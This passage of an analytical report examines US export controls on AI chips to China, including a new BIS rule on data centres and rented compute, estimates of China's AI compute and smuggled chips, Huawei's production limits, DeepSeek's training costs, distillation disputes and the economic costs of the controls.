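The requirement also applies when a data center changes customers. An operator in Thailand that bought chips to serve Thai banks needs a license before it turns over 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, even if it bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with Nvidia. Building the chips into foreign equipment does not remove the requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

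Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." BIS cannot retrieve chips that an operator already has, but it has some influence because the operator will need new ones before long. Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge. Companies that read the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think they were obeying the law.

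BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shopper. These also run on AI chips, and some of China's largest chip renters, including TikTok's creator ByteDance, use recommender systems heavily. The exemption spares a business with little military value, but its limits will be hard to enforce because an operator can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model without moving them.

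The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and BIS says its aim is to control compute in foreign data centers. It therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that remotely rents a chip in Virginia. Lawler's bill would give BIS clearer authority over such cases by bringing remote access under export law.

### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The rule also requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The commerce secretary can add more countries. Sales to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them, which Stan says it must do monthly. A Malaysian competitor of Microsoft in Johor therefore cannot get the same chips without a license, though Microsoft can.

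The Diffusion Rule also favored American cloud companies, and it set quotas for the same five countries. The new rule sets no quotas and leaves out most of the countries that had protested, such as Poland and Portugal. Instead, BIS threatens to impose import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the export control system.

BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to a license requirement to have advanced chips made abroad. It removed some of the ways a factory can overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company is located. Without this change, a Chinese designer that could no longer rent advanced chips could try to have them made instead.

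The rule first affected Southeast Asia. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's news summary of an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia had told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries there. The firm counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. Such early figures may overstate the lasting loss, because sellers often stop shipments until their lawyers have read a new rule.

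### The repeal of the control on model weights

The same rule formally repealed most of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation known as the Diffusion Rule. The repeal covered 4E091, the classification the framework had created for the weights of advanced closed models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

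The repeal of 4E091 removed the only entry on the control list written for the weights of general-purpose AI models. Companies had never had to comply with it, so their day-to-day practices did not change. By late 2026 the leading closed models had very likely passed the entry's threshold, but their developers no longer faced a possible license requirement for placing the weights on a server in a country such as India. They still have a commercial reason to protect the weights, but the government no longer has a rule setting how well they must do so.

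BIS now tries to control the same models by controlling the hardware. According to the preamble, the remote access control is meant to keep companies in the embargoed countries from training and running advanced models on rented American chips. A company that has stolen a model's weights or downloaded an open model still needs chips to run the model, and using American chips in a foreign data center now requires a license above 12,000,000 TPP. The control does not apply if the company runs the model on chips in China, whether Huawei made them, Nvidia sold them under license or smugglers brought them in.

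## What the controls did to China's computing power and AI

Four years after the October 2022 controls, China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and its best AI chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. The gap in AI models is much smaller. In December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American models on sale. This is partly because Chinese developers use smuggled chips and rent chips abroad, and because developers can easily learn from one another's models.

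### China's share of AI compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. This measure ignores memory and software, so it undervalues the H20 and probably overvalues Huawei's chips, whose software is immature.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to about 15 percent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data and finds that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting chips that China made itself. When Epoch AI counted by owner instead, it found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling.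 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 15 percent of the capacity of large AI computers in China in March 2025, but its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

In spring 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count all the computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. Zakaria added up company filings, smuggling cases and known data center projects.

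| How Chinese companies got the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

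The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk took as the world's supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's supply at 17.1 million, which would raise the share to 16 percent. A day after the first estimate, a second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He called his method the less precise of the two, so the match may be luck.

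According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China has to increase its supply at the same rate just to keep its share.

### Huawei's recovery

Huawei has regained much of what it lost after 2020. In August 2023 it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, the phone whose processor SMIC made at 7 nm. By 2024 its revenue from consumer products had recovered to 339 billion yuan, still 30 percent below the 2020 level, and its total revenue was almost back to the 2020 record. Some analysts concluded from the phone that American policy had failed. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) said so in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, within two weeks of the phone's release.

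*Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

The most detailed study of what Huawei can make is *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, which Epoch AI updated in September 2026. It modeled each source of memory available to Huawei, calculated how many chips that memory could supply, and converted that number into H100-equivalents.

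| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei almost doubled its output from 800,000 chips in 2025, but it will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6 percent. Google received about 2 million H100-equivalents of its own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

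Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 performs almost seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend. Epoch AI calculated that the B300 does only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and offers the same memory speed per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300.

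Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that each chip is about a third as fast as Nvidia's, but that the system outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack because it has five times as many. But it needs far more silicon and electricity, and Huawei is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used company statements and satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

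### Factories, memory and lithography

SMIC got past the 10 nm limit less than three years after BIS set it in December 2020. It has since moved to a denser process called N+3, which fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC has no EUV machines and China is unlikely to build its own before then.

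The design of the Ascend 950 reflects this. Its predecessor used two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The new chip depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei chose two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, giving up speed to get more working chips. If a process leaves an average of 0.2 random defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of the larger dies will have no defects, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones.

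SMIC's capacity is growing all the same. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and projected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

Huawei lacks the memory to use that many. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has only begun to produce the stacks in quantity. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in the 2026 estimate, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that limits their uses. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled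 foreign memory.

If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It would be somewhat higher, at about 3 percent in 2028, if the comparison used memory speed instead of arithmetic. Epoch AI also tested a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as China makes for it, and its output in 2028 would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. These forecasts depend on guesses about how fast CXMT improves, but they would have to be very wrong for Huawei to match Nvidia.

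### The prediction of import substitution

CSET's analysts warned in 2019 and 2020 that restricting chips would lead China to replace them with its own. That has partly happened. Nvidia made about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, but by ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies have supplied about half of the compute now in the country.

Many of these Chinese chips contain foreign-made parts. Researchers who took apart an Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had replaced Nvidia's design but still depended on foreign factories. Carrick Flynn's version of the warning, in which the outcome depended on equipment controls, fits the record better than Jason Matheny's. Limits on equipment have held Chinese designers back, though less than they might have. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that Huawei's network of chip factories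 bought $7.3 billion of foreign equipment in 2024.

American policy also caused only part of the switch from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, because some of Huawei's customers would have bought Nvidia chips if the Chinese government had let them. The government told companies to avoid the H20 in the summer of 2025 and has been slow to allow imports of the H200. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China in the eleven months after President Trump approved their sale.

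Chinese developers still tend to prefer Nvidia for training when they have the choice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blamed Chinese chip software, which it called unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan reported training a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether that was technically plausible. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips can now handle large training runs, at least for a company willing to put up with the difficulties.

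### Smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers start from known cases and estimate how many they have missed. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China's smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounts these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect around a quarter of all smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was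 likely to sell.

Two cases dominate the first estimate, making up almost nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list. In one, employees of the server maker Super Micro are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, auditors in 2025 could not find about 50,000 of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought. No court has ruled on either case. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips. If Nvidia is right, the list's total falls by more than a third. The published estimates are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on the CNAS model.

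SemiAnalysis gave a larger figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., November 12, 2026), writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The firm tracks how many AI chips leave the factories and where they go, and it finds more chips shipped than data centers outside China report having installed. Only subscribers can see the full data, so outsiders cannot check it.

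The amount of computing a gigawatt can support depends on the chips. Including servers and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2. The 1.5 gigawatts would equal roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 1.9 million if they were all B200s. Both are well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but SemiAnalysis's figure covers a period ending almost a year later, and Epoch AI found that smuggling was increasing.

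Trade statistics provide separate evidence that AI servers reach China through other countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap shows how much arrived through other countries. Much of this trade could be ordinary servers, which need no license. But the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests they were AI servers, and Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion worth in 2026. Epoch AI found a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips that the United States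 restricts, which may be why these imports appear in China's statistics.

Documented cases cover much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million in total, but said this almost certainly understated the trade because it had used only six months of government records. Prosecutors have recently pursued bigger targets. The United States charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

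### Rented chips

Renting is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. Zakaria started from known projects, such as a data center in Johor, Malaysia, where ByteDance uses Oracle's chips, and added an allowance for unreported ones. American cloud companies declined to tell him how much of their capacity Chinese customers use.

Smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of ChinaTalk's total. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, came to nearly the same proportion in November 2026. Most of the renting was legal, since the United States did not restrict it until that month, so it reflected a gap in the rules more than a failure to enforce them. Zakaria doubted that chips so far from China were much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data. That seems too pessimistic, because the delay matters between chips that work on the same model,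 and in a rented data center those are side by side. China's limits on sending personal data abroad may be more of an obstacle.

*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Blackwell chips in the models themselves. Nvidia has never had permission to sell these chips to China. The signs show which chips a developer used but not where the chips were, so they cannot show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

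### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI still required so many chips.

V3's final training run took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to $5.6 million. The figure is credible given the model's design. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and it learned from 14.8 trillion pieces. With the usual six operations per weight:

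6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

If V3 had used all its weights for every token, training it would have taken 18 times as many operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable open model that does use all its weights, took more than ten times as many operations to train as V3.

DeepSeek proved that skilled engineers could get close to the best models with a small fraction of the usual compute, but not that the chip controls had failed. It trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese customers could buy legally until BIS restricted them in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 116,000 before then. V3 was therefore evidence that the first limits were badly drawn, but it provided little evidence about the later ones. V3's reported $5.6 million training cost excluded the cost of buying the chips, paying staff and running all the earlier experiments.

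The company ran short of chips as soon as it became popular. In February 2025 it stopped letting programmers add money to their accounts because its servers could not keep up.

### The gap in models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the closed models that companies sell. For each open model, Raschka counted the days since a closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

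Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found open models 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. A single benchmark can make a model look better than it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues pointed out that every benchmark belongs to a particular period and argued against judging all models by one set. They also thought open models had become much more useful. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but by August 2026 Kimi K3 could handle many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

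These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, so they understate the lead of an American developer that tests a model internally for several months before release.

### Why a small gap in models can go with a large gap in compute

A few leading Chinese companies can gather enough chips to train a large model even when the country as a whole is short of them. A training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 30,000 H100s for a few months, or around 1 percent of the compute ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies can use.

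Adding compute also improves models at a diminishing rate, as the scaling formula of Kaplan and colleagues implies. A shortfall in compute can be expressed as time. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends improve the best models each year as much as an elevenfold increase in compute would. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, but otherwise equal, would be about 11 months behind.

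By the same arithmetic, Kimi's 93-day lag implies a compute gap of less than twofold. Moonshot may have had nearly as much compute for this one model as its American competitors had for theirs a few months earlier. Bloomberg has reported, citing Chinese financing documents, that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. More likely, Moonshot had fewer chips and avoided some of the work that leaders have to do first. A follower already knows which methods succeed, and it can learn from published research and the leaders' models.

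A shortage of compute should show up more clearly in how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run than in the quality of its models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Low prices in China explain some of this revenue gap, which makes it an imperfect measure of the shortage, but it is much closer in size to the gap in chips than to the gap in models.

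### Whether AI software is still hard to control

The most valuable AI software today is the weights of closed models, which the 2019 and 2020 advice against software controls did not cover. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese company stole the weights of a leading American model. In that respect, software has been easier to control than early analysts expected.

Guarding the file does not stop others from copying what the model can do, however. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason well, without using any of R1's weights.

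American companies accuse Chinese competitors of training on their models' answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot tell how much the answers helped. If each exchange contained 2,000 pieces of text, 16 million would equal about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek's V3 learned from, though examples of good reasoning are far more useful for training than ordinary web pages.

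A developer can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But it has to sell answers to earn money, and any answer could be used to train another model. The US government has no practical way to license each answer under export law.

Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. An American rule on weights would have delayed others' access to this level of ability by months at most, because that is how long open models now take to catch up. Controls on chips and equipment have coincided with a lag of about four years in Huawei's hardware. The early analysts were right to prefer controls on hardware, although they did not foresee that Chinese companies would give the best models away. Many American start-ups now build on these models, according to Patel and colleagues.

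### What the controls cost

Nvidia lost sales, but it could sell most of its chips to someone else. In the quarter ending in July 2025, it sold no H20s in China, and its revenue from the chip fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its revenue from data center processors was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier. A lost Chinese order costs Nvidia little while customers elsewhere are waiting for chips. It would cost more in a slump, or if Huawei used its protected market at home to become a serious competitor abroad.

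Companies without Nvidia's waiting list of buyers did worse. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies that supplied Chinese customers targeted by export controls. After the controls, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than the wider market would have predicted, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their revenue, employment and bank loans also declined, and the report found no sign that they replaced the lost Chinese customers with new ones elsewhere. Share prices reflect investors' fears, so the $130 billion may overstate the eventual damage, and the study covers only the early years of the AI controls.

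Makers of chipmaking equipment, by contrast, sold more for a while because Chinese factories stockpiled machines before each new restriction. In SemiAnalysis's study of Huawei's factories, American companies supplied more than half of the foreign equipment. Some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years, and some went to factories that will eventually compete with the equipment makers' American customers.

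China has spent heavily to replace what it cannot buy. In May 2024 it set up a third Big Fund with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two combined. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a newer state venture fund of around $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing. China would have spent part of this anyway, since it set up the first Big Fund in 2014, before the controls. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China is still 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of chip supplies.

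### China without the controls

These figures don't show what China would have achieved if the United States had kept selling to it. There is no comparison case, and the controls coincided with the AI boom, which would have changed the market anyway.

Supporters of the controls can point to Nvidia's past sales, roughly a quarter of which came from China in 2022. If Chinese companies had acquired a quarter of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have about 5 million, compared with the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside the country. That estimate is probably too high, because American companies have spent so much on data centers that China's share would have fallen anyway. Black-market prices are better evidence, since they don't require guessing what would have happened without the controls. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two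 times the manufacturer's price, which nobody would pay if the controls did not matter. Supporters can also point to SMIC, which would surely have bought EUV machines if it could. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

Critics can answer that the purpose of the controls was to hold back Chinese AI, not to lower China's chip figures. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and the recent gap is no wider. If four years of restrictions have not widened it, the United States may have lost customers and strengthened Huawei for little in return. A chip shortage also encourages Chinese developers to write better software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI considers a plausible way for Huawei to improve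 faster than one would expect from its hardware. In August 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese companies had largely overcome the restrictions.

The executive's remark does not fit Huawei's production figures. The critics' point about models is harder to dismiss, but it may be too early to judge. Chinese developers trained their 2024 and 2025 models partly on chips they had bought legally, and until November 2026 they could also rent almost as many as they could afford. Huawei built most of its chips with foreign memory from a stockpile that is only now running out. The strictest version of the controls has therefore been in force for only a few weeks.
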